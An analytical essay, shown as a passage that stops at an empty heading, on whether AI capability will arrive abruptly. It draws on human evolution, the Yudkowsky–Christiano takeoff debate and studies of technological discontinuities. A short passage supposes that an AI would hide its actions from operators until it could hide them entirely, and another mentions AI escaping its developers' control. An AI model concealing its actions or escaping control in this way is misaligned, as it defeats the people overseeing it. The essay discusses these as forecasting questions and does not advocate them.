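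Evidence from more recent societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. They also acknowledged that earlier tests had produced conflicting results. (Mark Collard is an author of both this paper and the 2016 criticism, which is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because a pattern among recent farmers may not explain what happened in the Palaeolithic.)

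Better tools can also feed more people, so the influence could run both ways. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models such a loop. Separate groups combine their inventions when people migrate, some of the combinations allow the population to grow, and small changes in population size have disproportionate effects on the number of skills. If something like this happened, there may not have been a single cause. Better memory makes copying easier, better copying makes a larger brain more useful, and both can support a larger population. Püschel and colleagues say that accelerating brain growth is consistent with such a loop, but their data aren't enough to identify which factors were part of it.

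### Could an observer have read the precursors?

There were certainly precursors. Chimpanzees use around 20 types of tool, and according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, the earliest hominins likely had comparable abilities. The paper's statistical estimate is that hominins began making flaked stone tools around 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest in Paige and Perreault's data. Before they made flaked tools, they may have used sharp bone or naturally sharp stones.

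The tradition also seems to have been very stable. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple flakes and cores of the early Stone Age. They found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make the tools. This would mean that copying could preserve a simple skill for an extremely long time. But Paige and Perreault's comparison shows that inexperienced people can make tools of similar complexity, so repeated reinvention might also help explain the unbroken record.

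An observer 700,000 years ago with a complete record of the past would have seen that the most complex tools had gained about one step in more than a million years. Brain volume had grown considerably without any great improvement in tools, then hardly changed for 800,000 years. A cautious forecaster could reasonably have expected more of the same, and anyone who had warned 1.5 million years ago of a sudden jump would have seemed wrong for hundreds of thousands of years.

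Based on the models, the observer could have made better measurements. They could have taught a task to one hominin, let that one teach another, and counted how many steps survived at the end of the chain. They could also have tested how many items a hominin could remember in order. These abilities may have been improving while the tools stayed nearly the same, as the neutron counts in Fermi's pile rose while it produced almost no power. But Fermi knew what value his ratio would have at the threshold. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the accuracy needed to reach the threshold can be 85% or nearly 100%, depending on how much the population already learns from others. An observer would therefore have needed a good theory of culture to interpret the results.

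Later observers would have had more evidence. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks that the first modern humans in Central Europe made on objects. Its statistical analysis finds that the sequences could carry about as much information as the earliest stage of proto-cuneiform, the system of signs that preceded writing in Mesopotamia. This doesn't show that the signs meant the same kinds of things. Still, if the comparison is right, hunter-gatherers had the capacity for such a system about 35,000 years before anyone in Mesopotamia used one to keep accounts. Somebody who tested them then might have recognised the ability, but could have predicted little from their numbers and way of life about what their descendants would do with it.

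## Does the human case tell us what to expect from AI?

AI developers know that a modified ape brain can lead to cities and spacecraft, which no observer of early humans could have known. Yudkowsky has long argued that this should affect what people expect from AI. By his own later account, he was arguing in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson against the view that skills are domain-specific and progress is smooth. He set out his position at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and argued about it again with Christiano in a long written exchange (2021). The most recent version is in the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

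### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but these texts support the following reconstruction:

1. Human brains differ little in design from chimpanzee brains, and evolution produced the difference in a short time.
2. Humans can nevertheless do far more, including many things evolution never selected them to do, such as building nuclear plants.
3. Among possible designs for a mind, there are therefore places where a small change brings a large and broad gain in ability.
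4. AI developers could reach such a place too.
5. The systems they build just before reaching it need not have a proportionate share of the later ability or impact.

It follows that AI could go from limited to very broad ability with few visible signs beforehand. To conclude that it probably will, Yudkowsky also has to assume that developers won't first find a kind of AI general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to run out of control. He thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect developers to find one, and told Christiano that they were asking for "a specific miracle".

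In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky supports the first premise with a calculation. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is 875 generations. If one improvement is useful only when another is already common, they have to evolve in sequence. At 25 years per generation, seven million years leave time for about 320 such steps. This doesn't limit the total number of changes, because many independent improvements can evolve at once, but it makes it unlikely that humans have a mostly new brain.

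Yudkowsky thinks that because developers can plan, they could get as far as evolution did. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because useful intermediate forms are rare, while an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build towards it. He therefore expects every stage to be easier for engineers than for evolution. Evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years for the first stage and another 90 for the second.

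This step is weaker if AI doesn't resemble a brain. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that if the second stage did take 90 years, he would conclude that developers had matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like one, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. Language models could be an example. In 2021 he described GPT-3 as less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but better than one at a wide range of text problems. Developers who get their results this way may be nowhere near the point where a small change turned an ape into a human.

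### Better algorithms or a larger brain?

Yudkowsky's account of what changed in the brain has shifted. In 2013 he wrote that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic". He argued that if quadrupling the size of an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. In the 2025 supplement, he and Soares describe the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware".

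The two descriptions are compatible. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2013 that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, and he explained how size and design are connected. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink. Hominin brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile.

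If human intelligence came mostly from larger brains, enlarging a model within one paradigm might be enough to cross a threshold. If it came mostly from better algorithms, developers may need new ideas, and the amount of computing power they use will be a poor guide to how close they are. Yudkowsky took the second view in 2013, when he called forecasts based on computing power alone pointless. He thought extra hardware might set off a runaway process by itself, but saw very little way to estimate the chance.

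He has also changed what he uses the human case to show. In 2013 he used it mainly as evidence against diminishing returns, since evolution did not take ten times as long to make each successive improvement in intelligence. He predicted explosive growth because of feedback, since an AI could redesign its own brain and humans can't. In 2021 and 2025, he presented the human case as evidence of a threshold.

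The older paper contains a good objection to this newer use. Yudkowsky wrote that selection on brains probably became much stronger once hominins began to compete mainly with their brains. The wide gap between humans and chimpanzees could then be the result of a great deal of selection with ordinary, proportional returns. If so, there was no threshold, and the gap opened quickly because selection was strong.

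### Was evolution selecting for something else?

Christiano accepts that humans became far more capable in a short time, but he thinks this happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. In a 2018 essay, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, he argues that a chimpanzee's life hardly depends on science, technology or the accumulation of culture. Evolution can't favour an ability because it will matter to a distant descendant, and it acts mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge on to the next generation even if their group benefits enormously. There could therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but there would have been little selection pressure for them.

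Christiano thinks a trait under selection changes gradually, while other traits can change very quickly. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly than it did in human evolution.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defends this argument, compares it to his own study of physics. Someone who has learned a lot of physics can pick up abstract algebra much faster than a typical beginner. A graph of their ability in algebra would show a sudden rise, even though their ability in physics had improved steadily. The graph would not show this rise if they had studied algebra from the start.

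AI Impacts gives a similar reply and infers that someone who selected for the things humans are good at should be able to produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat less capable. *Homo floresiensis*, which made sophisticated tools with a brain of about that size, offers some support, although its ancestors may have had larger brains.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution's target doesn't change what its result shows about possible minds. Natural selection doesn't add too many genes at a time, so if humans became able to master so many new domains at once, a few changes to a brain built for a chimpanzee's life must be enough. Christiano's reply relies on this claim too, since he says that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology. They disagree about what happens when somebody looks for such changes on purpose. Christiano thinks developers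 will find them early, in systems that are still weak in other ways, so the first general AIs will be less capable than humans.

Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but denied that a weak start would mean slow progress afterwards. Early humans couldn't write code or do exact arithmetic, while the first general AI may already do both far better than people. Its developers could also give it 100 times more computing power as soon as they saw an exciting result.

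Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a system with 95% of the design should have at least 10% of the impact. He says that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin handled 10% as many transactions. These examples show that the inference can fail, but not how often, because he chose them to illustrate failure and because customers in both markets tend to gather around one winner.

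Christiano made the narrower claim that earlier systems will be able to do practically the same thing as the decisive one, only less well. If an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, there should have been one years earlier that could do it in a month, and that one would have started first. He applied the same reasoning to humans, arguing that cultural evolution should have overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast, so there is no reason to expect it to have been vastly faster at that point.

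Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that moment was. Nobody can give a date, but the evidence from stone tools seems to support Christiano. The number of steps needed to make the most complex tools grew over as much as 600,000 years, and brains were growing for most of that time, so there may have been a very long period in which neither process was far ahead of the other.

### Would developers find the important changes early?

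Selecting for usefulness may not help much if developers overlook simple ideas for decades. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considers this problem in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to their AIs.

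Ngo calls a change simple if a fairly short period of selection for culture, such as 100,000 years, could produce it. If such changes exist, evolution could have progressed gradually but didn't. If they don't, culture may be nearly useless until a species is close to human in other respects, and then quickly become very useful. In that case, selecting directly for culture would do little to make progress more gradual.

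Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture:

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate that it matters most |
|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful to animals with less general and social ability | 40% |
| Culture is useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly | 45% |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% |

To support the idea that culture becomes useful abruptly, Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work on copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of learners lasts about 10 steps on average, and at 95%, about 20. One reader objected that this shows how long a given skill survives, but what matters is how many skills animals can pass on. Ngo agreed that this was a good point.

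The second explanation fits Christiano's argument best. An animal that can speak gains nothing unless another can understand it, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. But Ngo notes that altruism evolved despite similar obstacles, for instance by starting among relatives, so it is unclear why useful early forms of culture wouldn't have done the same.

Shah thinks Ngo's question about oversights misses the main difference. He argues that even developers who search no better than evolution should make gradual progress if they keep choosing the more useful system. He also doubts that poor understanding makes jumps more likely, because building nuclear weapons took deep insight into physics. Ngo worries that people could look in the wrong direction for long periods while computing power accumulates, so that whoever finds the right idea will have far more computing power to use.

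The two also disagree about a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects this to go much more smoothly than human evolution did, while Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would be similar.

Laboratory evolution gives each of them some support. Under direct selection, *E. coli* evolved the ability to eat citrate within weeks instead of years. But Lenski's digital organisms never evolved the logic function EQU without rewards for simpler functions, and even with those rewards the last step was abrupt. Developers can choose the more useful of two models only if the models already differ in usefulness, so direct selection smooths progress mainly when partial success is worth something.

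Ngo's point about computing power depends on how computing power combines with ideas. Suppose a system's performance is the square root of the computing power it uses, and a new idea raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6. The idea doubles performance with 1,000 units of computing power and quadruples it with a million, so a later discovery, made when more computing power is available, causes a bigger jump. If computing power can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth fills the gaps between discoveries and makes progress smoother. Ngo thinks AI has probably moved from substitution towards the situation where ideas multiply the effect of computing power, but he is very uncertain.

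Developers may also aim less directly at usefulness than Christiano's argument suggests. They trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that broader skills would follow. Ngo thinks that such training could produce abilities nobody quite intended, for much the same reasons that evolution did. Christiano accepts that this often happens while training one model, but says it doesn't happen across the research community, where people can drop less useful models. This defence is reasonable as long as the models appear one after another and differ only moderately.

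Ngo regards the two questions as closely connected. If they were independent, his estimates would imply only a 15% chance that both answers are yes. He doesn't treat this as a strong case against Christiano, and says that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### A bottleneck on passing on knowledge

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks the human jump has a specific cause that AI development lacks. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he points out that each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning but usually passes only its genes to the next. Humans got around this by also passing on some of their knowledge through culture.

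He estimates the size of the effect by assuming a brain updates itself twice a second. This comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one for evolution. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The estimate treats one update in a brain as worth at least one generation of natural selection, which is hard to verify. Even if each update were worth only a thousandth as much, culture would still advance about 100 times faster than evolution.

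AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training millions of tiny models and deleting each one. They train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering that work would be a modest gain compared with the factor of about a billion that Pope thinks evolution had left unused.

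Pope concludes that if we understand why humans advanced so suddenly, and the same mechanism doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't use human evolution to forecast how fast AI will develop. The inference is fair, but it is doubtful that we understand why humans advanced so suddenly. Researchers still disagree about whether memory, language, copying or some combination of them caused the jump, and culture could have been both a cause of it and a result of better brains.

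In 2013, Yudkowsky discussed a similar idea, that if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold humans have already crossed, AI can't get the same gain by crossing it again. He replied that individual ability matters too, since chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also suggested that humans may be only 1% of the way across the threshold, because AIs could copy complete skills from one another. But he allowed that the first 1% might bring more benefit than the other 99%.

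AI may have a smaller bottleneck of this type. When a language model works out how to do something during a conversation, its parameters normally don't change, so the next conversation starts without that knowledge unless someone has stored it. This could be part of the weakness in long-term memory that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in the 2025 supplement. They suggest that something could "click" once developers fix that weakness. Developers can already save a model's notes or train later models on its work, so much less is lost than when an animal dies. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start.

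Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AIs could speed up AI research or find new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and points out that researchers can study early forms of both in current systems.

### People can do what AI can't yet do

People can make up for an AI's weaknesses, whereas an animal with one serious weakness may die of it. Ngo gives this as a natural reason to expect the economic value of AI to grow fairly continuously, even if developers overlook big ideas. He has also suggested that our ancestors had no such help, and could have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn from another intelligent species that already had culture.

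Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long tasks. AI does some of them almost instantly, and people spend all their time on the rest.

| Tasks AI can do | Output compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 times |
| 15 | 1.18 times |
| 50 | 2 times |
| 90 | 10 times |
| 99 | 100 times |

Output rises long before AI can do every task, so there are plenty of precursors, but it rises most steeply at the end. Going from 98 of 100 tasks to 99 doubles output because it halves the work left for people. Once AI does the last task too, only its own speed limits the project. People make the early stages smoother by doing the tasks AI can't, but they also limit output until AI can do those tasks itself.

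Christiano expects that by then people will be improving the output only modestly, so removing them will make little difference. This could happen if AI can do the last tasks badly before it can do them well. Yudkowsky replied that this does not describe well how humans dropped out of top-level Go. He accepts something like Ngo's point about people filling the gaps, but uses it to explain why AI may have little effect on economic output until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy.

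Some skills also can't be divided between a person and a machine. AI Impacts observes that we can't combine the speed of a computer that drives unsafely with a human's steering. And people won't help an AI do things they want to prevent. If an AI can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators, nobody will hide the remaining 5% for it. If it waits until it can hide everything, as Yudkowsky expects, its behaviour could change suddenly after a small improvement in its ability.

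### When effort offsets a threshold

Developers might also smooth out a threshold by working harder to reach it. AI Impacts gives the example of guns that become 100 times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. If current guns reach 100 metres per second, it would be worth spending almost 100 times as much to make one that passes 500. Manufacturers would make the faster gun as soon as they could do it for slightly less than that. The new gun would be much better than the old one but also much more expensive, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money.

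But the speed of guns would jump. By this argument, thresholds in value make progress smoother on economic measures and can make it less smooth on technical ones. AI Impacts says that nuclear weapons seem to fit, because explosive power per unit of weight rose abruptly but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump. It adds that the argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

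A smooth rise in value for money gives little reassurance that dangerous abilities won't arrive suddenly. A government facing an army with 500-metre guns would care more about the guns than about their price.

The argument also depends on manufacturers knowing about the threshold. Suppose an ordinary gun is worth $100, one that reaches 500 metres per second is worth $10,000, and the cost of making the faster gun halves every year. Manufacturers who know its value start selling it when the cost falls just below $10,000, so buyers gain very little at first and more over the following years. Manufacturers who think it is only slightly better than an ordinary gun wait until it costs about $100, which takes almost seven more years. Buyers then suddenly get something worth $10,000 for $100.

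AI could be closer to the second case, since nobody knows where its thresholds are. AI Impacts argues that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it rather than leaving such a cheap improvement until the end. But developers would do this only if they expected those gains. Yudkowsky imagines a company that invests $100 million in a larger version of a new system only after the system produces an exciting result. Nobody had made that investment after seeing the slightly worse system that came before.

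Christiano expects less room for such surprises as AI becomes a bigger industry. He attributes jumps like AlphaGo's to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the previous records, and thinks such jumps are harder once many companies are spending heavily. He told Yudkowsky that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from a cumulative total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

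The effort that goes into an ability also depends on who benefits from it. By Christiano's own account, there was little direct selection for culture, partly because the benefits went mostly to groups and distant descendants. Similarly, a company has no commercial reason to work towards an AI that can escape the company's control, so the profit motive won't make that ability improve gradually. The ability may still improve gradually if it depends on skills that customers pay for, such as planning and programming.

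### How much can one case show?

Even if human evolution crossed a threshold, we know of only one such case. Any species able to discuss the question must have crossed whatever threshold there is, so it isn't surprising that ours did. We can't infer from our existence how many other lineages improved their brains slightly and gained only a slight advantage.

Yudkowsky considers a related worry, that human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke. He imagines many people who each have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than that on average. Among the lucky few who open all five, a lock that takes 100 hours on average will take no longer than one that takes ten, and the successes will be spread randomly over the five hours. By the same reasoning, extremely unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligent life should be far apart in Earth's history. The time from *Australopithecus*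 to *Homo sapiens* is too short for that transition to be a plausible example of such a step.

This makes it reasonable to think that the last stage was not very hard for evolution once apes existed. But an easy stage can still be gradual, so this doesn't show that the change was sudden. Ape brains also already had hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind them, so their case gives us little evidence about whether small changes to a neural network will have a similar effect.

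The human case is even less useful for predicting timing. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet that would distinguish their views, and one topic they discussed was Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected its usefulness to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or took a massive leap within two and was adopted by programmers everywhere.

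## How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

Human evolution is a single case, but many technological trends have records from before and after a major invention. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched such records for sudden jumps, partly to find out how surprising a jump in AI would be. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes their method and results.

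### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it puts a technology ahead of its trend. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of ten years or more and calls those of at least 100 years large.

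According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers treated past trends as straight lines or exponential curves unless the data very clearly had another shape. If the early data were sparse or erratic, a new point could be decades ahead of the best guess without being very surprising, so a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend.

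### Ten clear jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of possible jumps and investigated 38 trends in around 21 areas, mostly ones that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more ahead of the earlier trend, and 15 had one of at least a century. The investigation found 88 jumps from 63 events, since one event can break several records. Most of the jumps were in trends too irregular for them to be remarkable, but ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century.

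| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
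| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

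Four of the ten concern the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, so they are less varied than the number suggests.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year but supplied about 14% of all progress in an average trend. Such rare jumps can supply this much because each equals many years of ordinary progress. Suppose a trend has one jump every 1,000 years, equal to 163 years of ordinary progress. The other 999 years supply 999 years' worth, so the jump accounts for 163 out of 1,162, or 14%. About two thirds of the actual trends had no large, clear jump, while in the rest such jumps supplied 38% of progress on average.

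The yearly rate also depends on how it is averaged. Averaging the separate rates for each trend gives 0.1%, but pooling all the years gives only about 0.02%, because some trends begin with thousands of years of poor data. Someone who wants to know whether AI will jump next year needs a yearly rate. The 14% is more relevant to someone who expects AI to reach a much higher level eventually and wants to know whether it will get there by a sudden jump.

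Grace wrote that the results made discontinuities look more common than she had thought, though still not that common. An older AI Impacts page on AGI had said that discontinuities of more than about ten years' progress were rare on measures that people naturally care about.

### Where the jumps occurred

The clearest pattern is that discontinuities were more common in trends for what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful characteristics of a product other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came close to measuring a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and they had only two discontinuities between them, neither of them large.

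This supports Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother when people select for an outcome directly, but only weakly, because many of the product features overlap. The tallest structure, the tallest freestanding structure and the tallest building are separate trends in the study, and the Burj Khalifa alone caused discontinuities in several of them. Product features are also easier to measure than usefulness, so researchers are more likely to notice a jump in them.

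By Grace's rough count, progress abruptly sped up or slowed down at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. If the relationship is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Grace warns that this was a quick observation and that someone should check it before relying on it.

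Part of the relationship may come from the method, because a trend that speeds up can look like a jump when measurements are far apart. If a measure that rose by 1 unit a year starts to rise by 20, the first new point is 19 years ahead of the old trend if measurements are annual, and 95 years ahead if they are taken every five years. AI Impacts normally starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster period, so the first points after a trend speeds up can easily count as jumps.

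The Pyramid of Djoser may be an example of a technology jumping ahead of its trend. It was 62.5 metres tall, while the previous record was about 13 metres. Within about a century, four more pyramids had raised the record to 146.5 metres. Grace considers the change in growth rate the more basic event, and the first pyramid just its start.

### Famous inventions without a large jump

Several celebrated inventions hardly show up in the data. Penicillin did not put the fall in US deaths from syphilis, one of its main uses, ten years ahead of its trend. Deaths fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in broad use. An earlier medicine already worked, and Grace thinks, from a tentative look at the literature, that penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take.

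AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current period of AI research, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates. Chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018 and were never more than four or five years ahead of the trend (AI Impacts gives both figures). The speed and distance of telecommunications and the energy of particle accelerators also had no ten-year jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but AI Impacts considers the data too uncertain to call this a clear jump.

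These results show that an invention can be important without being far ahead of its trend, but some are weak evidence that progress was smooth. The contest that AlexNet won had only two earlier years of results. Deaths from syphilis depend on how many people catch it and seek treatment, as well as on how good the medicine is.

Printing is a particularly difficult case. Book prices fell sharply after the press was invented, but they had also fallen sharply not long before, apparently because paper had replaced parchment. AI Impacts counted several jumps in the number of books produced, including one around the time of the press, but didn't consider that jump clear because it had only one figure for every 50 or 100 years. The more obvious change was that production began to double every 43 years instead of every 104.

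### How much depends on the researchers' choices?

AI Impacts chose its 38 trends because they were likely to contain jumps, and it doesn't claim that they represent technology in general. It describes the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends. But the study could have missed jumps, since it covered some trends for only a short period.

Sparse early records can create apparent jumps. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to be more than 1,000 years ahead of their trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it doesn't know about the machines that came before them. It counts a point as a possible jump only if there are at least two earlier points, which removes the worst cases but doesn't guarantee a reliable trend.

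The same rule leaves out the first success on a new measure, because it has no earlier points. The telegraph is on the list only because ships had been carrying messages across the Atlantic for centuries. A forecaster worried about AI gaining an entirely new ability can therefore learn little from the counts, unless the ability also affects some older measure.

The choice of curve can matter more than the data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* examines the largest warships of the Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. With straight lines and exponentials, their cargo capacity has 11 discontinuities of more than ten years and their weight has six. Both measures have none if the researchers instead use a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity at a particular date. For cargo capacity the formula is

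capacity = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3),

where c and d are constants fitted to the data. The capacity becomes infinite when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero, in about 1869.

On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead of the trend instead of 416. No ship built then could have been further ahead, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size 11 years later. The curve also soon failed, since it took about 40 years for anybody to build a ship that was larger than the *Great Eastern* on many measures. The hyperbola is a better objection to the jumps before about 1850, when the date it gave for unlimited size was still some way off.

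Nuño Sempere, who independently investigated some of the same questions, found a similar problem in the time needed to travel around the world. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives the size of four jumps in two ways, one treating each day saved as equally impressive and the other treating each halving of the time that way.

| New record | Years ahead, counting days saved | Years ahead, counting halvings |
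|---|---|---|
| Later explorers, 1586 | 203 | 240 |
| Liners and trains, 1870 | 740 | 1,986 |
| Aircraft, 1931 | 11 | 40.5 |
| Yuri Gagarin's orbit, 1961 | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin cut the record time for going around the world by only about 31 hours, close to what the trend in hours predicted. But he was about 18 times as fast as the previous record holder. Counting how many times the record time halves seems more sensible here, because the trend in hours would eventually predict a journey that takes negative time.

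### A less selective sample

Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* later tried to estimate how common jumps are among technologies that weren't chosen because they had jumped. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each one, usually after reading its Wikipedia entry. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the sample).

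This sample is better than AI Impacts' for estimating a frequency, but its measurements are worse. Sempere did not calculate most of the jumps, and he acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. He guessed that a third of his 12 big cases would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and clear jump, which would be four out of 50, or 8%.

A reply from a researcher on the AI Impacts study allows a rough check. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, including seven he had listed as plausibly having a big discontinuity. It had found a large and clear jump in three of those seven. If the same share of his 12 big cases had such a jump, that would be about five of his 50 technologies, or 10%. AI Impacts found such jumps in 32% of its own trends, so choosing promising cases may have roughly tripled the rate.

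The comparison is loose because an entry such as robotics covers many separate trends, which gives it more chances to contain a jump. The same researcher pointed out that the choice of category also matters for AI. A jump in AI's ability to diagnose cancer would count as a jump in the field, but would be much less worrying than a jump in its ability to predict world politics.

Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Among the technologies with a big jump, leaving out printing, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever came later. From this he estimated a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will have a jump at some point. He expected only about a tenth of technologies to have a large and clear one, so the overall chance is about 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the match may be partly luck, because the two calculations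 cover different periods and define a jump differently. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large and clear jump at some point to 30%, and says he didn't do this in a principled way.

### Trends in cost

Economists and physicists have studied larger collections of trends, usually to find out how well people could have forecast them. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened next. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. In a follow-up test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually missed in the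 same direction and by similar amounts, so knowing cumulative production would rarely have warned a forecaster of a surprise.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large such surprises are. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant fall in cost. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

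τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the typical error one year ahead.

After Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year, their model matched the errors of more than 6,000 forecasts quite well. They found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than the model predicts. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress appeared to be slightly slower than predicted, so the surprises were not mostly sudden improvements.

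Their figures for solar panels show how unusual a ten-year jump would be. The price fell by about 10% in an average year. To get ten years ahead of its trend in one year, it would have had to fall by about two thirds, which is nearly seven times the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

This doesn't rule out rare jumps. Forecasts based on only five yearly changes are so uncertain that the model already allows for large errors. The sample also consists of whatever data could be found, and 39 of the 53 technologies are in the chemical category. Still, the contrast with AI Impacts' ships and towers is large, and it agrees with the pattern in AI Impacts' own data. Cost is close to what buyers care about, and the three AI Impacts trends that came closest to measuring overall value had no discontinuities either, although they were hard to measure.

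Newer datasets are broader but less useful for finding jumps. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes one with 71 performance measures in 28 areas of technology. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports that rates of improvement in this line of research range from 3.1% to 65% a year and stay roughly constant over time. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patents to estimate a rate for every area of technology, including those without performance records. All three represent long-term progress as exponential. A single rate for each area is useful for comparing areas, but it can't show whether progress was steady or came in a few large steps.

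### Long pauses followed by steps

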